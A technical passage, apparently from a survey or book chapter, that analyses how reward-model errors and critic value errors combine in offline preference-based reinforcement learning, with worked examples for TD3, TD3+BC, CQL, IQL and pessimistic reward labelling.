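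Benchmark scores are consistent with this explanation. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports results for SAC, a successful online actor-critic algorithm, trained on fixed datasets with their true rewards. On Walker2d data from an expert controller, SAC scored −0.3, while plain imitation of the same data scored 125.7. SAC scored lower than imitation on all three expert datasets but higher on all three datasets of random behaviour. One likely reason is that random actions cover more of the possible range, which leaves the policy fewer unrecorded actions to exploit. Imitating random behaviour also achieves little.

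Training uses the critic's value estimates for unrecorded actions, but only in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues note that the finished policy may still reach states missing from the data when it runs. Fujimoto and Gu suspect this is why the offline policies they examined performed unevenly, with poor episodes even when their average performance was reasonable.

### Taking the lower of two critics

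Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger's algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target for both:

$$y = r + \gamma\min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The target uses slowly updated copies of the critics, and TD3 adds a little noise to the next action so that the policy cannot exploit a narrow peak in the value estimates.

In the example with four equally good commands and errors of up to 2, the first critic overrates its favorite command by 1.2 on average. If the second critic's errors are independent, the lower of the two estimates for that command is 0.13 too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues accept some underestimation because the policy avoids underrated actions, so their errors don't spread in the same way. In their online tests, using the lower estimate mattered on Walker2d, where removing this step cut the final return from 4,565 to 2,579,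 but made little difference on HalfCheetah, a running robot.

Fixed data weaken this protection because two critics trained on the same records can share an error, just as reward models in an ensemble can. If they value the kick at 130 and 126, the target uses the lower value, 126, which is still far above the kick's true value of 20. Adding critics does not necessarily solve this. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that members of large ensembles lose their independence when they all learn from the lowest estimate.

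TD3 reduces overestimation only in the value of the next state, by taking the lower of two critics' estimates. The reward $r$ is added outside this minimum and is the same for both critics, so taking the minimum does not correct errors in the reward.

### Staying close to recorded actions

TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu, adds a penalty for moving away from the recorded action, a form of imitation known as behaviour cloning. The policy maximises

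$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q|}.$$

In *SelfBC* (2024), the critics learn just as in TD3. The penalty affects their targets only by changing which next actions the policy proposes.

For example, suppose the recorded motor command is 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the kick is 0.9. The penalty for choosing the kick is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The critic values the recorded command at 100 and the kick at 130, and the average estimate is 100. With Fujimoto and Gu's setting of $\alpha = 2.5$, the kick's extra 30 is scaled to 0.75, which exceeds the penalty, so the kick still scores higher. With $\alpha = 1$, it is scaled to only 0.30, and the recorded command scores higher. A low $\alpha$ gives more protection but makes real improvements harder to adopt. In their experiments, performance hardly changed between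 2 and 3 but began to fall on some tasks at 1 and at 4.

Without the penalty, the algorithm did poorly on all the fixed datasets except some of the random ones. The method remains a common starting point, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, presents it as a simple and strong baseline.

Dividing by the average of $|Q|$ makes the balance independent of the units of reward. If every label doubles, $Q$ doubles and $\lambda$ halves. But the scaling doesn't distinguish reliable labels from unreliable ones. The cloning penalty ignores the labels, so it favors copying a recorded action equally whether or not its reward is accurate. Any preference among recorded actions comes from the critic, which is trained as if their labels were correct.

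### Penalising the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy free and lowers the critic's estimates instead. In its most common version, the critic minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour that produced the records and $y$ is the usual target. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it mainly lowers the highest estimates. The next term raises the estimates of recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

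A simpler version from Kumar and colleagues shows the size of the effect. It replaces the logarithm with the average estimate under the learned policy $\pi$. If the critic can fit each state and action separately, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose the records contain a stride 90% of the time and a kick 10% of the time, while the policy chooses the stride 10% of the time and the kick 90%. This lowers the kick's estimate by $8\alpha$ and raises the stride's by $0.89\alpha$. The average reduction over the policy's choices is $7.1\alpha$. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this average as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two sets of action frequencies. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the records.

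Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of a policy is below its true value with high probability, although the values of individual actions such as the stride may still be overestimated. The proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the records. When they compared predicted values with actual returns, CQL's predictions were too low on all three tasks, as intended. The alternatives tended to overestimate, including those that took the lowest estimate from an ensemble. CQL also scored 91.1 on a mixture of random and expert Walker2d data, compared with 2.7 for the best of the other methods they tested.

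The guarantee allows for errors in the recorded rewards, but only random ones. Its margin for error shrinks with the square root of the number of times a state and action appear together, so a pair that appears 5,000 times gets about a seventieth of the margin of a pair that appears once. This is reasonable if each record includes a separate noisy measurement of the reward, because the noise averages out. A reward model makes the same error on all 5,000 records, and the guarantee doesn't allow for that. The penalty depends only on how often the policy chooses each action and how often that action appears in the records, so it is the same whether the rewards were measured or came from a reward model.

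### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, which Kim and colleagues used for their preference experiments, keeps unrecorded actions out of the target altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train an additional network, $V(s)$, to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in each state. The two networks minimise

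$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf 1(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad L_Q=\mathbb{E}_D\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big],$$

where $u = Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The weight on $u^2$ is $\tau$ when the action's value is above $V$ and $1-\tau$ when it is below, so a high $\tau$ pulls $V$ towards the best recorded actions. Statisticians call the result an expectile.

If a state has three equally common recorded actions, worth 90, 100 and 110, $V$ is 100 with $\tau = 0.5$, 103.1 with $\tau = 0.7$ and 107.3 with $\tau = 0.9$. $V$ approaches 110 as $\tau$ approaches 1 but never exceeds it. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking robots and 0.9 for mazes, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still gives 0.7 as the typical setting.

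Using a separate $V$ also avoids overvaluing an action because it sometimes leads to a good state by luck. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 120 or one worth 80. Ignoring immediate reward and discounting, the action is worth 100, but the 0.9 expectile over these outcomes is 116. $L_Q$ instead averages the outcomes of each action, and $L_V$ then gives more weight to the better actions.

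IQL obtains a policy by imitating the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With $\beta = 3$, an action whose $Q$ is 1 above $V$ gets about twenty times the weight of one whose $Q$ equals $V$. Errors in $Q$ for the recorded actions can still push $V$ too high, so Kostrikov and colleagues also use the lower of two critics' estimates.

A program could avoid favouring high estimates altogether by learning the average value of the recorded behaviour and improving on it once, but it would lose much of its ability to stitch. Kostrikov and colleagues compared such a one-step method with IQL. On nine datasets from walking and running robots, the total scores were similar, at 684.6 for the one-step method and 692.4 for IQL. On six maze datasets, most of which require stitching, the one-step method totalled 125.3, compared with 378.0 for IQL, 303.6 for CQL and 163.8 for TD3+BC.

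IQL also relies on the reward labels to determine which recorded actions are better. Kostrikov and colleagues rescale the rewards for the walking and running robots, but they divide every reward in a dataset by the same number, the difference in return between its best and worst trajectories, so the order of the labels doesn't change. A recorded action with a high label raises $V$ and gets more weight in the policy, whether or not the label is correct.

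### Equal trust in every label

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, trusting the reward labels often makes sense because the rewards come from the environment along with the states. Jiang and Xie set each recorded reward equal to the true one in their description of the data. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt describe the records, including rewards, as "information that we are certain about", in contrast to actions outside the data, whose quality is unknown.

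In the preference-based setting, the dataset still records states and actions, but a reward model predicts the rewards. Suppose one transition shows a stride that appeared in fifty comparisons, another shows a hop that appeared in none, and the model gives both a reward of 1. TD3, TD3+BC, CQL and IQL receive the same reward for both, and their objectives do not account for how many comparisons included each movement.

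## How reward errors and value errors combine

When a reward model supplies the labels, a policy's estimated value can be too high because the labels are too high or because the critic overestimates the return they imply. For a policy fixed in advance, the two errors add. Usually, though, the algorithm chooses the policy by comparing these same faulty estimates, and the resulting loss in performance can be larger or smaller than the sum suggests.

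### The errors of a fixed policy

Let $Q$ be the critic's estimate for a policy $\pi$, trained with the reward model $\hat r$. At each state and action, define

$$e(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a), \qquad b(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $e$ is the reward error. The Bellman residual $b$ is the critic's estimate minus the target computed from the reward model and the critic's next estimate, so $b$ is the negative of the shortfall $\delta$ in the earlier analysis of actor-critic methods.

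Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return from the start and $\hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,a_0)]$ the critic's estimate of it. The estimate can be rewritten as a sum over the whole trajectory:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

The negative part of each term cancels the positive part of the next, so only $Q(s_0,a_0)$ remains, as long as $Q$ is bounded. The true return is $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)]$. Subtracting it leaves $Q-\gamma Q'-r$ at each step, where $Q'$ is the next step's estimate. On average this equals $b+e$, because $r=\hat r-e$. The weights $\gamma^t$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

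$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[e(s,a)+b(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^\pi$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on each state and action. Jiang and Xie give this identity for a single reward function, and the split into $e$ and $b$ follows by substitution.

With $\gamma=0.99$, overestimating the reward by 0.05 at every step adds 5 to the estimated value. A robot that receives a true reward of 1 per step would have an estimated value of 105 instead of 100. A reward error of 5 confined to 1% of the policy's discounted time also adds 5, as does a Bellman residual that averages 0.05. If a reward error and a Bellman residual of these sizes are both present, the estimate is 10 too high.

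Reward errors of opposite sign can also cancel. For example, an error of +0.05 half the time and −0.05 the other half has no net effect. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, gives a more cautious bound that ignores this cancellation. If the absolute reward error averages at most $\delta$ over the states and actions the policy visits, the resulting Q-function error averages at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

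A critic that fits its targets perfectly has $b = 0$ everywhere, but it can still be wrong because the whole reward error remains. Researchers can estimate $b$ on recorded transitions, although Jiang and Xie explain that when transitions are random, the raw training loss also contains noise, and removing it requires fitting another function. Researchers cannot measure $e$ at any individual step because neither dataset contains the true rewards.

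### What an overestimate costs

An estimate that is 5 too high may do no harm, because the program only needs to rank the policies correctly. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimated value and $\pi^*$ the best policy. The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

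The middle bracket cannot be positive because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimated value, so the loss is at most the underestimation of the best policy plus the overestimation of the chosen one. Xie and Jiang (2020) prove a version of this bound in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* for a policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state.

Suppose the critic's values are exact for the reward labels it is given, but every label is 0.05 too high. If episodes never end early, every policy's estimated value is 5 too high. The overestimation of the chosen policy is 5 and the underestimation of the best policy is −5, so the bound on the loss, which is their sum, is zero. If the reward errors can instead be anything between −0.05 and 0.05, the loss can be as much as 10.

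An older argument bounds the largest error in the Q-function, here 5, then doubles it and divides by $1-\gamma$. The resulting bound is 1,000, which is useless if no policy's return can exceed 100. Xie and Jiang avoid the extra factor by summing the errors along the two policies' paths.

In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare bound how much worse the chosen policy can be than the best one. The bound is small if at least one good policy's value isn't greatly underestimated and no policy's value is greatly overestimated. Overestimating even one bad policy matters because the program might choose it. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare argue that realistic tasks have many bad policies, few good ones and too little data to value most of them accurately. A program can then perform badly even with almost unlimited data from a near-optimal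 policy, because those data contain little information about the alternatives.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces value overestimation to the dependence between the chosen policy and the estimation errors. The same dependence makes the highest of several reward estimates too high on average. Jin, Yang and Wang call it spurious correlation and argue that it gets worse over several steps, as it becomes harder for the data to cover every state and action. In the preference-based setting, the choice of policy depends on the errors in both the reward model and the critic.

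### Choosing among ten policies

Suppose ten policies are equally good and the estimate of each policy's value has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 too high on average. The table includes a second source of error of the same size.

| Errors in each policy's estimate | Standard deviation of their sum | Average overestimation of the winner |
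|---|---|---|
| One source | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Two independent sources | 1.41 | 2.18 |
| Two sources that coincide | 2.00 | 3.08 |

When reward errors and value errors are independent, the policy with the most inflated reward labels is seldom the one that the critic overestimates most, so the overestimation doesn't double. It doubles if the same policy has the largest error from both sources, and it cannot grow further because the largest sum of the two errors is at most the sum of the largest error from each source.

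Selection also makes independent errors look related. In the second row, each source adds an average of 1.09 to the winner's error, although the two sources are independent across all ten policies. Finding both an inflated reward and an inflated value in a trained policy therefore doesn't by itself show that the errors share a cause.

Since the ten policies are equally good, this overestimation doesn't lead to a worse choice. Suppose instead that a good path is worth 10 and a bad one 8, and that the program estimates the good path's value correctly. A reward error that adds 1.5 to the bad path's estimate raises it to 9.5, so the program still picks the good path. A value error of 1.5 alone would also leave the choice unchanged. With both errors, the estimate is 11, so the program picks the bad path and gets 8 instead of 10.

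The threshold can also keep a second error from adding to the loss. If the reward error alone were 3, the program would already pick the bad path, so adding a value error of 1.5 would make the estimate worse without increasing the loss. In the next table, the errors on the bad path are no longer fixed but drawn from normal distributions with mean zero. The estimate for the good path is still exact.

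| Standard deviation of each error | Average loss, one source | Average loss, two independent sources | Average loss, two sources that coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

When the errors are small compared with the gap between the paths, a second source of error more than triples the loss if the two are independent and multiplies it by seven if they coincide. When the errors are large, one source already causes many wrong choices, and a second raises the loss by only 17% if the two are independent and 30% if they coincide. Limiting one of the two errors can therefore greatly reduce the loss when both are small, but leave most of it when both are large.

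### Why the errors may coincide

Both errors tend to be large where there is little data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes large value errors to unfamiliar actions, and a reward model is also less accurate on movements unlike those in its comparisons. Researchers usually take the compared segments from the behaviour dataset, so a movement missing from that dataset is usually missing from the comparisons too.

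This explains why the errors would be large in the same places, but not why they would have the same sign. If sparse data made both errors large but their signs were independent, the relevant figure for ten equally uncertain policies would be 2.18 rather than 3.08. The signs might agree if both networks learned from ordinary walking that faster is better and extended that pattern to speeds at which the robot falls. This is plausible but depends on how the two networks extrapolate.

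Some errors can occur even with plenty of data. Jiang and Xie describe a known result in which fitted Q-evaluation diverges even with unlimited data, exact fitting and a family of functions that contains the correct answer. This can happen because each round's targets may lie outside that family. A reward model can also be wrong about movements that appear in thousands of comparisons, for example if the judges don't add up rewards as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. There is no obvious reason for these two kinds of error to coincide.

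*OPRIDE*, an offline method from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), relies on the two errors occurring together. It trains several value functions on different reward models. Where their estimates vary most, it treats the reward as too high and reduces the discount factor, so that later rewards count for less. But a stride with a reliable label can also have an uncertain value if it leads into a hop with an unreliable one, because the stride's value includes the hop's reward. If every reward model overestimates the hop's reward by the same amount, that error won't make the estimates vary.

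### Recorded often, compared rarely

The two datasets don't cover the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a policy would spend 10% of its discounted time hopping, and hops make up 1% of the steps in the behaviour dataset and 0.01% of the steps in the preference dataset. The coverage ratio for hops is then 10 in the behaviour dataset and 1,000 in the preference dataset.

In Jiang and Xie's bound, the policy's Bellman residual can be up to 3.2 times its typical size on the data, the square root of this ratio. By the same argument, reward errors can be up to 32 times their typical size on their own dataset. If both typical sizes are 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, the Bellman residual contributes at most 3.2 to the policy's value and reward errors at most 32. The figure for reward errors may still be too low, since the comparisons constrain the total rewards of segments and only indirectly the rewards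 of single steps.

These are worst-case figures based on how often an action appears. Jiang and Xie show that the bound can be much tighter when the value function is linear in known features and the family of functions can represent every target. The data then need to cover the features the policy encounters, but not its exact actions. Similarly, a reward model might learn from other movements how much to penalize a hard landing, and then score a hop correctly without any hops in its training data.

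The number of steps in the comparisons can also be a misleading measure of coverage. For the locomotion tasks, Tu and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments, or up to 800,000 steps. One of their Walker2d datasets has a million transitions, so if the segments were chosen at random, a little over half of the transitions would appear in at least one comparison. One of the datasets for the running robot HalfCheetah has only 201 trajectories of at most 1,000 steps, so the average transition would appear about four times. A hundred pairs of 100-step segments, the smaller number in Kim and colleagues' locomotion tests, would cover at most 2% of a million transitions.

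The larger preference datasets are mainly short of labels. Each comparison provides one judgement covering 400 steps, so a step's reward can be poorly determined even when the step appears several times.

Removing the uncompared behaviour would eliminate the mismatch, but it would also remove data that help train the critic. When Tu and colleagues trained their method on the preference dataset alone, its average locomotion score fell from 82.9 to 73.4. In these tests, at least, the benefit of the extra behaviour outweighed any harm from its less reliable labels.

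### A wrong label on a recorded step

Tu and colleagues give an example in which the critic makes no error of its own. An agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$, passes through $s_3$ or $s_4$ and finishes in $s_5$ or $s_6$. The behaviour dataset contains four trajectories, all of which also appear in the comparisons. The step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ has a true reward of 2, but the reward model estimates it at 3.

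Suppose the route from $s_1$ through $s_3$ to $s_5$ earns a total reward of 3.5, the step from $s_1$ to $s_4$ earns 1, the step from $s_2$ to $s_4$ earns 3, and the step from $s_4$ to $s_6$ earns 0. These values fit the rankings in the example, and the reward model predicts all of them correctly.

| Path | In the data as a whole? | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1 \to s_3 \to s_5$ | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
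| $s_1 \to s_4 \to s_6$ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| $s_2 \to s_4 \to s_5$ | Yes | 5 | 6 |
| $s_2 \to s_4 \to s_6$ | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| $s_1 \to s_4 \to s_5$ | No, stitched | 3 | 4 |

From $s_1$, going to $s_3$ is worth 3.5. Going to $s_4$ appears to be worth 4, which is 1 plus the best estimated reward from there, 3. The program therefore takes the stitched path and earns 3, which is 0.5 less than it would have earned by going to $s_3$.

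The mistake can't be detected from the judge's choices. In the example, the judge prefers $s_1 \to s_3 \to s_5$ to both paths that end in $s_6$, and prefers $s_2 \to s_4 \to s_5$ to $s_1 \to s_3 \to s_5$ and to $s_1 \to s_4 \to s_6$. The estimated totals predict all four choices correctly. Training on single labels can cause this kind of error. The path $s_2 \to s_4 \to s_5$ wins both of its comparisons, so the loss keeps falling as its total rises. No losing path contains the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$, so no comparison pushes that step's reward down.

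If the judge is noisy, repeated comparisons could correct the estimate, because $s_2 \to s_4 \to s_5$ has an 82% chance of beating $s_1 \to s_3 \to s_5$ under the true totals but a 92% chance under the estimated totals.

Every step on the stitched path is in the behaviour dataset, so a penalty on unrecorded actions doesn't affect it. Action counts are only a rough guide. The agent went once from $s_1$ to $s_3$ and once from $s_1$ to $s_4$, so counts don't distinguish those steps. From $s_4$ it went twice to $s_6$ and once to $s_5$, so a method that favours common actions would mark down the mislabelled step, but would do so even if the label were correct. Tu and colleagues argue that methods such as TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning don't fully deal with such errors, and they train their policy to stay closer to whole recorded trajectories with high returns.

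Implicit Q-learning can still choose correctly here, depending on $\tau$. It values $s_4$ between the recorded outcomes, which are 0 twice and 3 once. With $\tau=0.7$ the value is 1.6, so going to $s_4$ appears to be worth 2.6 and $s_3$ looks better. With $\tau=0.9$ the value is 2.45, and $s_3$ still looks better, at 3.5 to 3.45. With $\tau=0.95$ the value is 2.7, so $s_4$ appears to be worth 3.7 and looks better. At the two lower settings, the method would reject the stitched path even if the reward of 3 were correct and that path were the best one from $s_1$, so its correct choice here doesn't come from detecting the wrong label.

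An action's estimate can be unreliable even if the action appears in the data. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that recorded samples differ in uncertainty, and that the more uncertain ones can mislead a program that picks the highest estimate.

The critic in the stitching example computes the exact values implied by its reward labels, so the Bellman residual is zero. It overrates the stitched path by 1, entirely because of the reward error. The example shows how a wrong label can get past the usual offline restraints, but it doesn't show reward and value errors making each other worse.

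### Whether the errors compound

One error can in fact enlarge the other. In the earlier example of a robot with an unrecorded kick, the critic valued the kick 0.5% above the recorded command, and the recorded command's estimate settled at 198. That assumed a correct reward of 1. If the label is 1.05, and the critic's error on the kick is still 0.5%, the estimate must satisfy

$$Q=1.05+0.99\times1.005\,Q,$$

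which gives 208. The reward error of 0.05 now adds 9.9 to the estimate instead of 5. The higher label raises the value of the recorded command, which raises the estimate for the kick, which then enters the next target. If the critic overrated the kick by 1% instead, the same reward error would add 500. Here "compound" is the right word, because the value error grows in proportion to the values that the reward model has inflated. If the critic's error on the kick were a fixed amount, the reward error would add only its usual 5.

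Errors can also build up over repeated rounds of fitting. Xie and Jiang note that the worst-case loss of fitted Q-iteration, which learns the best policy's values by repeated fitting, grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is 10,000, versus 100 for the two algorithms they analyse. The larger factor applies to errors in fitting the values; when the critic is exact for its labels, reward errors are multiplied only by the smaller one, as in the bound of 10 above.

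In other cases, "compound" is too strong a word. For a fixed policy and given values of $e$ and $b$, the identity contains no product of the two. Tu and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss of a pessimistic learner, and the two sources of error appear as separate terms in that bound. The reward term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The value term shrinks as either the comparison dataset or the behaviour dataset grows, with a separate measure of coverage for each. Unlimited behaviour data would remove the value term but leave the reward term unchanged. The bound assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and that the learner plans for the worst plausible reward, which their practical algorithm does not do.

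Errors can offset each other. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two actions worth 0.8 and 0.4, in which the program must learn both the reward and how the environment responds to actions (the transitions). Given the true reward and a pessimistic estimate of the transitions, the program picks the worse action and loses 0.4. If it also estimates the reward pessimistically, both actions score 0, and it may break the tie in favour of the better action and lose nothing.

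## Whether both errors must be repaired together

Dual regularisation guards against reward errors and value errors by restraining the reward model and the policy with two separate penalties that share no information. A coupled method instead makes the restraint on the policy depend on uncertainty about the reward, or the reverse. Coupled methods are usually harder to compute, so it matters whether repairing both errors requires one.

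### Compounding errors and the need for two repairs

Errors that make each other worse don't necessarily have to be repaired together. In the earlier choice between a path worth 10 and a path worth 8, the program estimates the good path exactly, and the errors inflate only the estimate for the bad one.

| Reward error | Value error | Loss with no repair | Loss after repairing only the reward | Loss after repairing only the value |
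|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the two errors are 1.5 each, they compound, as before, but repairing either one is enough to stop the program from choosing the bad path. When they are 2.5 each, either error alone causes a loss of 2, and the other adds nothing to it. The program then keeps choosing the bad path until both errors are repaired, though the two repairs can be made independently.

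The earlier example of the unrecorded kick, where the critic's error multiplied the reward error, is similar. The true value was 100, and the two errors together raised the estimate to 208. Correcting only the label lowers it to 198, while correcting only the critic lowers it to 105. In that case, compounding is a reason to repair the critic first.

The argument for a coupled fix therefore needs other support. It rests on four premises:

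1. Which reward uncertainty matters depends on which policy the program chooses.
2. A value penalty computed from the behaviour dataset contains no information about which labels are guesses.
3. The right strength for that penalty depends on the scale of the learned reward, which scarce or noiseless labels fix poorly.
4. Separate worst cases, added together, can give a policy a lower score than any reward consistent with the data would.

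### Deductions that follow the policy

Reward errors matter only for behavior that the best policy or the chosen policy produces. If a reward model's scores for crawling are uncertain but neither policy ever crawls, the uncertainty does no harm. It may therefore seem necessary to know the policy before choosing where to estimate rewards cautiously.

Making a reward model cautious by lowering its labels also lowers value estimates, because the Bellman equation adds up the discounted deductions along each policy's own route. Suppose the model subtracts 0.5 from the reward of every hop. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that hops all the time loses 50 in estimated value, one that hops for 10% of its discounted time loses 5, and one that never hops loses nothing.

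Lower labels also help because a value penalty treats guessed and well-supported labels alike. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that plain reward prediction can overestimate rewards, which "undermines the pessimism in offline algorithms". In the earlier example, the comparisons contain no hops, so the reward model has to guess their reward. If it gives each hop 1.2 and each stride 1.0, the estimated value is 120 for hopping forever and 100 for striding forever. The value penalty barely lowers the estimate for hopping, because hops are common in the behaviour dataset.

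If the reward model's uncertainty is 0.5 for a hop and 0.05 for a stride, subtracting it from the labels gives values of 70 for hopping and 95 for striding, so the program now strides. The value penalty still does not depend on where the labels came from, but the labels now reflect the reward model's uncertainty.

This works only if the uncertainty estimate is good. If a whole ensemble shared an error, the deduction would miss it, but so would a coupled method that used the same ensemble.

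### What two separate penalties can guarantee

Pessimistic labels followed by pessimistic value learning, or sequential pessimism, come with a performance guarantee. Hu and colleagues study a dataset in which a small part has numeric rewards and the rest has none. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$. Their method, Provable Data Sharing, fits reward weights $\hat\theta$ to the labelled part. It can then give every transition the label

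$$\tilde r(s,a)=\max\big\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\,\sigma(s,a),\,0\big\},\qquad \sigma(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ is the identity plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the labelled transitions, so $\sigma$ is large for features that are rare in those transitions. The true reward is never negative, and the multiplier $\alpha$ is large enough that, with high probability, no label exceeds the true reward. A pessimistic offline algorithm then learns a policy $\hat\pi$ from these labels.

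Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, bound the loss of this procedure. Let $J_r$ be the return under the true reward and $J_{\tilde r}$ the return under the lowered labels. Then

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)=\big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_{\tilde r}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\tilde r}(\pi^*)-J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)-J_r(\hat\pi)\big].$$

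The last bracket cannot be positive, because the lowered labels never overstate a policy's return. The middle bracket is the offline algorithm's error on the labels it receives, and it doesn't matter for this purpose whether those labels are true. The first bracket is what the lowered labels cost the best policy. Each label is at most $2\alpha\sigma$ below the true reward, which gives

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Gamma(D)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}.$$

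The term $\Gamma(D)$ depends on the recorded transitions but not on which of them have reward labels. The other term depends on reward uncertainty along the best policy's route, which supports the premise that the policy determines which reward uncertainty matters. If $\alpha\sigma$ is 0.01 at every step of that route and $\gamma=0.99$, this term equals 2. The best policy appears only in the analysis, and the method can be run without knowing it.

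One step in the derivation of $\Gamma(D)$ is informal. The underlying bound averages over the states that the best policy for the lowered labels would visit, and those states depend on the labels. Zhang and colleagues replace this average with a maximum over the recorded transitions, arguing that pessimism keeps the learned policy close to the data, but the policy in the bound is not the learned one. The conclusion holds without this step because the standard proof for this kind of offline algorithm works for any comparison policy. Applied to the truly best policy, the proof gives a term that depends on how well the behaviour data cover that policy, not on the choice of labels.

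Hu and colleagues' own theorem also has two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each set covers the best policy. Unlike the coverage ratio $C_\pi$ used earlier, a higher $C$ here means better coverage. Adding 600,000 unlabelled transitions to 50,000 labelled ones of the same quality cuts the first term by 72% and leaves the second unchanged.

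That theorem instead takes its labels from the single reward function in the confidence set that makes the highest estimated value as low as possible. Its printed proof has a gap, because it applies a result about a policy trained on the true reward to a policy trained on the pessimistic one. If that step were valid, the bound would have no reward term, which cannot be right when labels are scarce. Zhang and colleagues' proof, which uses per-step deductions from the reward, doesn't have this problem. Hu and colleagues themselves recommend those deductions as a simpler substitute.

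Hu and colleagues replaced the formula for $\sigma$ with the spread of ten reward models' predictions and trained policies with implicit Q-learning. On one group of maze tasks, lowering the reward labels raised the average score from 20.2 to 53.2. On another group in the same mazes, the score barely changed, from 42.2 to 42.5. For Walker2d, they combined labelled expert data with unlabelled random behaviour. The policy scored 2.7 with the predicted rewards, 39.5 with the lowered labels and 22.6 with the true rewards. Since the lowered labels led to a higher score than the true rewards, lowering them must have done something besides repairing reward errors. Perhaps it made the random behaviour look worse than it was, which pushed the policy towards the expert's actions.

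These guarantees and experiments use numeric rewards, but the three brackets require only that the labels never exceed the true reward. Labels derived from comparisons can also meet this condition, though the amount by which they must be lowered is different.

### A reward with no natural size

A penalty on value estimates must be proportional to the rewards. Suppose a well-covered path has an estimated total of 10, a poorly covered one has 12, and the penalty on the poorly covered path is 5. The program picks the well-covered path. If every reward label were ten times larger, the totals would be 100 and 120, and the same penalty would leave the poorly covered path ahead at 115. If every label were ten times smaller, the penalty would rule out the poorly covered path even if its total were five times that of the well-covered one.

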